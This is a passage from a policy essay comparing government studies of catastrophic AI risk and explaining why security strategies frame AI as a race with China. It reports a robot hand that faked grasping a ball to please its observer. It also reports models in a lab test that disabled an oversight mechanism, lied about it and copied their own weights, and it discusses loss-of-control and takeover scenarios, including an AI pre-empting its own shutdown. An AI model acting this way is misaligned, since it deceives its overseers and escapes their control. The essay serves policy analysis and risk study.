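A commenter on Mowshowitz's review said Meta had 350,000 H100s, which at the same efficiency could do that much computation in less than two days. An 18-month target therefore cannot apply to companies that already own large data centres, and the licence would have to restrain them instead. The target makes more sense for actors outside the licensing system, such as a criminal group or a state cut off from advanced chips.

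Better algorithms shorten the timeline even without more chips. If a new training method halves the operations needed, 18 months becomes nine, and regulators would have to halve the number of chips within the actor's reach to restore the margin. The Gladstone report warns, in a passage quoted by TIME, that controlling AI through computing power could become "impractical" if algorithms improve enough. It raises the possibility of blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but concedes that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

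### The thresholds and Anthropic's figures

The report sorts models into four tiers by the computing power used to train them. The table follows Mowshowitz's account of the example figures.

| Tier | Training operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 | Few or no special duties |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 | A required ability test, which can move a model to Tier 3 |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | Government approval and protection of the weights |
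| 4 | Above 10^25 | No training for now, because of the risk of losing control |

On these figures, GPT-4 fell in the prohibited tier a year after its release. TIME, however, describes the example cap as just above the computing power used for GPT-4. The two accounts are consistent only if the authors believed GPT-4 had used less than the outside estimate suggests.

Mowshowitz called the thresholds far too low. He suggested requiring approval starting at 10^25 or, more realistically, 10^26 operations, and prohibiting nothing below 10^27. One of the report's authors replied under his article that all the numbers were "solely examples" of how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, since any fixed figure would soon become outdated. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

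New figures from Anthropic can be used to test both sets of numbers. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Anthropic clarified that this figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that the company's largest models could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

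Mowshowitz's preferred threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which are far more capable than GPT-4 but used at most about five times as much computation. The report's cap of 10^25 would probably have caught many of them, so its low numbers look less extreme than they did in 2024. But that cap would also have prohibited GPT-4, which has been in public use since 2023 without causing a catastrophe, so no single compute threshold separates the harmless models of 2023 from the much more capable ones of 2026.

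The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly warned that rules based on training computation could quickly become outdated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal keeps Gladstone's successive thresholds but makes them voluntary. Kaplan acknowledges that loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

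### Reception and the authors' answers

The State Department confirmed to CNN that it had commissioned the study, but an official stressed, as the authors had in their disclaimer, that the views in the report "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors. In response to the report, a White House spokesperson praised Joe Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to legislate.

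Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a cap on training without some outside shock. Official policy at the time used computing thresholds only to decide which developers had to report their work. Allen also doubted that an American ban on open models would achieve much if developers could move to Europe. The report's authors replied that they had looked for alternatives to restricting open models, but that nobody could reverse a release. Their reply addresses the complaint that the ban was needlessly harsh, but not the problem of enforcing it abroad.

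Critics also objected to the report's anonymous sources. One employee of a "well-known AI lab" said that open release of a particular future model would be "horribly bad" because it might manipulate voters. Readers cannot judge how senior this person was or how many colleagues disagreed. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the authors' concern, thinks a sceptic could fairly assume that the report quotes the most worried few of the 200 people interviewed. He wanted to know what percentage of them considered their companies unprepared.

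Anonymity was reasonable for employees who might lose their jobs, but the report could have included such totals without naming anyone. Better evidence of concern inside the companies came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune. The letter does not confirm the individual stories in the report, and its signatories were reacting to much stronger models.

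Other critics thought the report was hype. Krietzberg objected that it depended on AGI, which many experts thought might never exist, and ignored harms that AI was already causing. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thought AGI was "a long way off" but still liked the proposals on supply chains and security. Doubts about AGI carry less weight now that AI companies use their models to help build new ones. The report itself acknowledged that companies might exaggerate their progress and that regulation could do harm if AI developed slowly.

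Beall left Gladstone to launch a political action committee for AI safety on the day the report came out. This gave critics a reason to see the report as advocacy, although a political goal does not make its analysis wrong.

Mowshowitz identifies a more important omission, which is that the report does not answer the argument that government regulates badly and that large companies could shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. An agency able to stop all large training runs would be an obvious target for such pressure. Mowshowitz still preferred regulation to doing nothing, but the report should have made that case itself.

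### What governments had done by late 2026

The table sets each main proposal beside the closest American or international measure.

| Proposal | Closest measure by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Observatory | CAISI's model tests and a classified cyber assessment |
| Task force to enforce safeguards | Super Intelligence Force, without statutory authority |
| Mandatory safeguards | Safety laws in three states |
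| Controls on chips | Limits on sales to China, with AI exports promoted elsewhere |
| Warning signs and contingency plans | A planned centre for sharing information on AI threats |
| Safety research | Federal support for work on interpretability and control |
| Licensing agency | None, although officials have held back some models |
| Liability for developers | Proposals, but no federal law |
| Limits on publishing weights | Official encouragement of open models |
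| Treaty and inspection agency | No body that inspects or limits training runs |

US policy has come closest to the Gladstone report's plan on monitoring. An executive order described by the Federation of American Scientists directs a small group of national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. Models that reach a secret score become "covered frontier models". The test avoids the main weakness of computing thresholds because it measures what a model can do, but it covers only hacking, and the public cannot see the standard.

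The Super Intelligence Force resembles the task force Gladstone proposed mainly in its membership. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael of the Pentagon (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). It has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), whereas Gladstone's version would have enforced mandatory rules.

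The Force is to carry out an accord with six frontier AI developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Harris and colleagues had argued that self-regulation would not be enough. The administration took the opposite view, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them when the White House presented the accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

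In practice, the administration has been stricter than this suggests. ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, wrote in August that the government was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". That gives officials some of the power of a licensing agency without the published rules that the Gladstone report called for. Developers cannot prepare to meet unpublished criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying any consistently.

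ARI also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, finds that one developer's framework states liability for severe harm only as a principle, which policymakers would have to turn into a workable rule.

Export policy moved towards Gladstone's position and then away from it. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips. Donald Trump withdrew them, and his AI Action Plan made spreading American AI abroad a central aim, according to CNAS (2025). The plan also encourages developers to publish model weights, which the Gladstone report proposed restricting. Both documents support preparing for incidents. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed the plan's centre for sharing information on AI threats as a step towards a government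 "nervous system" for detecting them.

### Gladstone's 2025 report on superintelligence

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) turned to how the United States could build superintelligence. The brothers spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data centre executives. The published version is 62 pages long, with some redactions.

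The brothers argue that China's government has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Chinese spies could then obtain an American breakthrough before American agencies understood it, and sabotage the company that made it. They conclude that the United States does not have a lead in AI until it secures its laboratories. They also worry about Chinese components in data centres and about the loyalty of some researchers.

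Gladstone's evidence shows a serious espionage problem but not that every company is compromised. Gladstone cites documented cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, and unnamed insiders who said foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. Mowshowitz had noted a year earlier that no stolen frontier model had turned up in public. That does not disprove the insiders' claim, since a spy agency would have good reason to hide a stolen model, but the claim still rests largely on their word.

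The brothers do not assume that a national project would succeed, and they say many of their security measures are needed with or without one. They also want a chain of command, similar to the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. If the government launches a project, they want it tied to operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries. That would give China more reason to sabotage the American project, the danger that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had described a month earlier.

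Gladstone's recommendations moved from restraint towards security and rivalry. The 2024 report warned that countries might start an AGI arms race and proposed a treaty to prevent it. The 2025 report said that the race to superintelligence "is already on" and that the government might need to start building a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre within months. Both reports express concern about theft and say that AI companies neglect security, so they differ mainly in the remedies they propose. The brothers did not abandon cooperation altogether, and discussed what it would require in *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

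In the 2024 report, loss of control was a reason to prohibit the largest training runs. In the 2025 report, the brothers present it mainly as an engineering problem for the project, since an AI weapon that behaves unpredictably is useless, and they say work on control must be balanced against "an imperative for speed". They concede in a footnote that superintelligence may be impossible to control and that this should be a "huge factor" in national strategy. If it is impossible, securing an American data centre against Chinese spies would not make the system inside it safe.

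## Other government-ordered studies of catastrophic AI risk

Two months after the State Department invited bids for what became the Gladstone report, Congress ordered a study with a wider scope. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, to assess dangers that could set back or end human civilisation. They must consult officials across the government, including the national security adviser and the head of NASA, and report to Congress within a year and then every ten years.

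The text, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, gives as examples pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". It does not mention AI, but the last example is broad enough to cover misuse, accidents and loss of control.

### AI beside volcanoes and asteroids

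Homeland Security and FEMA gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology in their chapter on pandemics. They reviewed unclassified research and, for each of six hazards, asked the same questions, including how a catastrophe might unfold and what could prevent it. They counted damage to ecosystems, social order and human capabilities as well as deaths, so a disaster that killed few people but brought down governments could qualify as catastrophic.

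| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | A three-kilometre object about every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps |
| Climate change | Under 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood |
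| Pandemics | No figure, but natural ones will increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | No figure, "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards by probability because evidence on several of them is sparse, and a single scale would hide the difference between volcanoes, which have a geological record, and AI, which has never caused a global catastrophe. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves emergency planners with no way to decide how much to spend on AI compared with pandemics.

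They also treat AI as a different kind of danger because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". An asteroid does its damage by hitting the Earth, whereas AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It could do this by helping malicious people, or by running important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. They cite a 2017 experiment as an example of a machine following the letter of its instructions but not their intent. Researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball.

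This account works well for misuse and for failures in power grids or financial markets, but less well for loss of control, where the AI system would be the source of the danger even if it acted through people and machines. The RAND team found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years, and called the odds over a century unknowable. The note supporting the 30-year judgment cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether new abilities in AI models really appear suddenly. Neither subject settles whether people could lose control of a capable system by the 2050s. The team also reports a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them AI experts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. That estimate is only opinion, but it shows that a lack of compelling evidence should not be read as a forecast that nothing will happen.

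The Act's definitions also affect how serious a takeover looks, because a risk is existential only if it involves human extinction. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky joked in 1970 that computers in control might "keep us as pets", which would count as catastrophic but not existential under the Act. The UN's disaster office uses a broader definition of existential risk that includes the irreversible end of human development.

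The RAND team lists preventive options for AI, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist and the ability to roll back a system that goes wrong. It calls recovery "not applicable" because the possible disasters are too varied and uncertain. This is the weakest part of the assessment, since the food and medical supplies the team recommends stockpiling against nuclear war would also help after a grid failure, whether or not AI caused it. The team even mentions stratospheric tents to contain the material from volcanic eruptions.

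### Homeland Security on weapons of mass destruction

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to study a narrower question, how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's weapons-of-mass-destruction office and its cybersecurity agency did the analysis, according to Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024). They examined which types of AI model might help someone mount a biological or chemical attack.

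The department concluded that wide access to advanced AI might improve attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" such attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). It was also concerned about the combination of AI with limits in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. A government can address those limits by tightening the rules on laboratories and suppliers, without solving any technical problem in AI. The department also proposed oversight of how developers train, release and publish models and of the data they use.

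Willis and colleagues give an example of how planning an attack is easier than carrying it out. Researchers changed a drug-discovery model so that it rewarded toxicity, and it suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Someone would still have to make the molecules, which one person quoted in the assessment called "another barrier", so the word "may" in the department's main finding is important.

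Biden received the report in late April 2024, and the department published it on 24 June. Presidential advisers had apparently suggested making it public, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan kept tests for the same kinds of weapons. The question in Biden's order did not cover a system that escapes human control.

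### Britain's papers for Bletchley Park

The British government asked about loss of control. In October 2023, a week before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published a set of papers on frontier AI. One drew on intelligence assessments of generative AI up to 2025, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for another paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*.

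That office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. But it thought such a threat "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*, because an AI system would have to outpace efforts to contain it and avoid being switched off. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly unlikely" means roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance, but the office may have meant something much lower.

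The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, describes two routes to loss of control. People might gradually hand decisions to misaligned systems, or the systems might actively reduce human control. The first route resembles the gradual handover that Mowshowitz found missing from the Gladstone report. The UK government says that the paper does not represent its policy.

The Government Office for Science also wrote scenarios for 2030, after consulting more than 70 experts across this work. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says the office "deliberately avoided" largely benign or favourable futures, and warns that it worked quickly and may have missed some evidence. Leaving out good outcomes makes sense for testing whether a policy can survive bad ones, but it also means that nobody can use the scenarios to judge how likely a bad outcome is.

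In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a new set of five scenarios to support long-term planning across government. They range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". In "Slow Burn", AI causes less disruption than expected, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The name of another scenario, "Augmented Growth", suggests that the office no longer considered only unwelcome futures.

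### An international assessment without recommendations

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park also asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and India. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

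The report does not bind these governments or necessarily represent their views. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no specific policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part, but it also allows them to accept the science without acting on it.

Bengio and colleagues give the most detailed account of loss of control in any of these studies. For it to occur, they write, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting with enough access to do harm. A customer-service chatbot would have fewer opportunities to do harm than a system that can create new computing resources, even if both ran on the same model.

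They report that experts disagree widely about the danger, with some considering human extinction plausible and others thinking AI will never have the required abilities. They also conclude that current systems lack these abilities but show early signs of them. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A model in the same study copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

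The writers used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is already out of date. At the time, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person half an hour, and the writers judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens one reason for thinking loss of control is distant, but it is only weak evidence about whether models would try to escape oversight.

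The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. According to Rudaw, the panel's 40 experts found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. They also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The lack of reliable methods is the more serious finding, because few technologies come with scientific guarantees.

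The panel's report informed the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva that month, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A full report is due in 2027. Yoshua Bengio chairs the international safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the agreement between the two documents is not fully independent confirmation.

### How the question shapes the answer

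The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Client | Question | Method | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Homeland Security and FEMA, under an act of Congress | What could set back or end civilisation within 30 years? | Literature review | Published with a disclaimer |
| Homeland Security, 2024 | President Biden | How could AI affect weapons of mass destruction? | Analysis by the department | Published after two months |
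| Government Office for Science, 2023 | British government | What might frontier AI do by 2030? | Expert consultation and desk research | Used for a summit |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Britain, on a mandate from the 2023 summit | What can AI do, and how can people manage its risks? | Review of research by over 100 experts | Support without obligations |
| United Nations, 2026 | UN member states | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | Assessment by 40 experts | Used in the Geneva talks |

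All five treat severe harm from AI as worth studying or preparing for. The commissions that Congress asked about technology and China had a different emphasis, recommending higher spending on AI and, in one case, a race to AGI. Much of this difference comes from the assignment, since people asked how a country can lead in AI will look more for obstacles to progress than for ways it could go wrong.

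The question each study was given did not determine its conclusion. The RAND team was looking for catastrophes but found the case for an AI takeover unconvincing. The British science office left out favourable scenarios but considered an existential threat highly unlikely. The National Security Commission on AI was asked about advancing the technology but still wanted people to keep control of nuclear launches.

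More seriously, no client asked researchers to weigh the two subjects together. Willis and colleagues mention "net risk", the danger that remains after counting a technology's benefits and protective measures, but do not estimate it for AI. A president deciding whether to speed up AI development would need such a comparison, including the danger of a rival getting ahead. Without it, officials can choose whichever study supports the policy they already prefer.

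### Whether studies postpone decisions

A sceptic could say that governments order these studies to show concern at little cost, without committing to act. The American assessment gives this view some support. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress, and the ten-year cycle for later reports is far too slow for AI. RAND also advised governments to develop plans where the evidence is adequate, which could delay planning for AI indefinitely, but it told them to adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve as well.

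*Senate Report 117-254* describes a U.S. Senate bill that called for a strategy to meet the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, and a national exercise to test it, in addition to a study. The final Act kept requirements for both a strategy and an exercise. Biden's executive order also went beyond a study, requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government while Homeland Security was still working on its report.

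In Britain, Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in the same week that his government published the Bletchley papers. The science office says departments have used its 2023 scenarios widely, though it is not a neutral judge of its own work. In Germany, Antonio Krüger, a member of the international report's advisory panel, called for a German AI safety institute to act on its findings when it came out in February 2026, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). Four months later, the government decided to found an AI security institute. The timing does not show that the report caused the decision, but it gives little support to the idea that studies replace action.

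## Why these documents treat AI mainly as a competition

Several governments have ordered studies that cover loss of control over AI, so officials know of the idea, but their security strategies deal mostly with rivals and suppliers. Nearly all the strategies leave out loss of control, while the demand to lead the world in AI appears mainly in American ones. These two patterns may have different causes.

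The table sets out five explanations, each with a prediction that the evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Security offices track adversaries | Analysts look for hostile intent, which an accident lacks | Dangers without an enemy appear only in other ministries' texts |
| Rivalry wins money and votes | Both parties in Congress will back a measure against China | People cite China in support of unrelated or even opposite policies |
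| Companies and commissions supply the expertise | Officials adopt the language of those who know the technology | Officials repeat the industry's warnings as well as its race language |
| Strategies are signals | Governments write to deter rivals and reassure allies | Officials talk less about the rival in private |
| Leaders fear losing the lead most | They have weighed the dangers and made a choice | They say the same in private and accept costs to stay ahead |

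### The habits of security offices

People trained to look for an attacker have no obvious category for an AI system that goes wrong on its own. This pattern appears in both the British reviews and the American threat assessments, which focus on foreign dangers.

Security offices do write about some dangers that have no enemy behind them, so the prediction fails in its strict form. Japan's 2022 strategy covers climate change and infectious disease, and the Pentagon's strategy of the same year called climate change potentially catastrophic. But those subjects had the backing of ministries, scientists and, in Washington, the president. Loss of control over AI had few such backers when officials wrote most of these texts. Habit probably explains why security offices don't raise the subject themselves, but habit doesn't stop them from including it when someone else insists.

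The 2025 American security strategy is harder to explain. Michael Anton reportedly wrote much of it, and the habits of government offices can't account for much in a text those offices barely worked on.

### Rivalry as an argument for opposite policies

Competition with China is one of the few premises that both parties in Washington accept. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warns that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China and avoid European-style regulation. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) finds the same insistence on security against China in every seriously ambitious American policy.

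Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives many examples of people citing China to win support for their position on a policy. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who calls this an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

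People also cite the rivalry to support contradictory policies. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to get American technology "out into the world". Donald Trump reversed Joe Biden's policy on chip exports, but both gave beating China as their reason.

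Amodei and Su may both be sincere, since people who want the same side to win can disagree about how. Citing competition with China does not always persuade Congress, which never came close to providing the $32 billion a year for civilian AI research that its own commission had justified on those grounds. The argument seems to help most when a proposal costs little or already has a strong industry behind it, as the chip subsidies did.

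### What the companies supplied

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI gave American officials enough reason to worry about a rivalry, even without lobbying by companies.

AI companies contributed the idea of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

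People also moved between AI risk research and national security policy. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI before joining the Biden White House, where he was one of several officials involved in the chip controls. His career shows that some people who took the race most seriously also feared AI itself.

Leaders of AI companies have warned publicly about both loss of control and China, but American security strategies include only the warning about China. If officials simply borrowed the language of their industry advisers, both warnings would appear, so someone in government must be choosing between them.

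Transformer's account also needs some care. It draws on a paper by its editor, its reporter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and another co-author. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the article in The Wire China that called the AGI race misleading, so Transformer's account and that article are not independent. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks it describes as influential.

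### Counting frames in the news

The most systematic count of race language covers journalism, not government documents. In *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI.

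The team had labelled 10,000 articles by hand for an earlier study and used that experience to write automatic searches for four frames. An article counted as "Competition" if "AI" appeared within about 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". The search for "Killer Robots" included "human control", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", so this frame comes closest of the four to covering loss of control.

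| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 percent of the articles used none of them. As a share of AI coverage, Competition and Killer Robots both peaked in 2015, when they were almost equally common. Killer Robots then faded, while Competition fell and levelled out. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that specialist foreign policy outlets took up the competitive view first and the general press followed.

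The study's 1,702 Competition results include 509, or about 30 percent, from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which organisations pay to distribute their press releases. Some of those releases may describe the contest with China, but the search terms included "strategic advantage", which a software firm might well promise its customers. The total therefore overstates how often journalists wrote about rivalry between states.

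Research on policy debates has also looked at themes other than competition. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), researchers fluent in English and Chinese read more than 40 government and company documents in the original. They recorded the risks each document covered, such as poor reliability, and the remedies it proposed. A search for mentions of an AI race would miss such concerns, which rivals may share while competing.

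### What officials say in private

Biden's senior officials also focused on China in private conversations with reporters, when they had less reason to send Beijing a signal. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that "regardless of what was said in public", every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. They also found officials "unusually blunt in private". Officials who brief reporters on background still expect them to use the material, so these conversations don't reveal secret deliberations. But they make it hard to argue that the public texts exaggerated the concern for effect.

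Strategies can still send unintended signals. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made things very difficult for people in China arguing for safety rules.

The blunt talk and public statements from the second Trump administration both support the idea that leaders really do consider losing the lead the greater danger. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Pete Hegseth, in a January 2026 memorandum, ranked moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

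US policy doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, even letting NVIDIA ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to dominate would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips it needs to compete. But some of Trump's advisers don't expect that. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Officials like Krishnan think the US loses if other countries buy Chinese technology, and they see selling chips as a way to prevent that.

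None of these officials has published a comparison of the two dangers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The experts could be wrong, but a leader who had weighed the risks would need a reason to discount their opinion.

The evidence favours different explanations for different parts of this pattern. Habit and the lack of an influential backer best explain why security strategies omit loss of control. The American demand for leadership in AI comes mostly from leaders' own beliefs, reinforced by an argument that wins votes from both parties. Companies made the competitive language stronger and profited from it, but their influence is only a partial explanation, because governments with far smaller AI industries also write about rivals and Washington ignored half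 of what its own industry told it. Signalling is the weakest of the five explanations.

### Two claims to emergency treatment

Securitization theory describes how a belief of this kind turns into policy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker makes a "securitizing move" by claiming that something threatens the survival of a state or something else people value. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can take measures that it would normally struggle to justify. The theory leaves open whether the claim is true.

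One of two competing claims about AI in Washington is that a rival's AI threatens American power. Officials have already used it to justify exceptional steps, such as the Pentagon's waiver board and the supply-chain risk label for Anthropic. But not every such proposal has been accepted. The review commission, for example, never got the AGI programme it wanted.

The other claim is that AI itself threatens humanity. The Gladstone report made this claim in 2024, but officials did not adopt the emergency powers it proposed. More recently, the government has held back some frontier models. This is an exceptional measure, but outsiders can't tell whether officials fear losing control of the models or fear what hackers would do with them.

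Treating a rival's AI as a security emergency has often served as a reason to remove restrictions, though emergencies usually bring new ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how talk of an arms race, especially since 2022, has limited regulation at home and reduced international efforts to "toothless statements of principle".

Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergencies cut debate short. Their warning applies to both claims. An agency with power to stop all large training runs could escape scrutiny as easily as a Pentagon board that waives testing rules.

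### The security dilemma

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself alarm others. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

It is hard to tell whether a rival's AI is meant for attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's network, and the data centre that runs it looks the same in either case. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each might expect to win a war.

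Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" that may already be under way. Washington restricts technology to keep its lead, Beijing responds by seeking leverage, possibly over Taiwan, and that response becomes a reason for further restrictions. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that race rhetoric creates the security dilemma, because each round of investment looks like proof that the race is real.

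Rhetoric probably matters less than they suggest. Chinese planners would notice chip controls and military AI budgets even if American officials described them modestly. The theory also assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. If a state openly seeks "global dominance", its rival can feel threatened without misreading its intentions, and the state would have to change its aim as well as its tone to reassure that rival.

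Rendall and colleagues describe another dilemma, between people and a very capable AI system. People might want to shut the system down before it grew too strong, and the system might expect this and act first. This dilemma is more speculative, since it presupposes a system that plans for its own survival. It would also be hard to fit into a strategy in which only states and armed groups count as adversaries.

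### A race between two teams

The model mentioned earlier in connection with Chinese intentions comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five ingredients:

- The number of teams, *n*.
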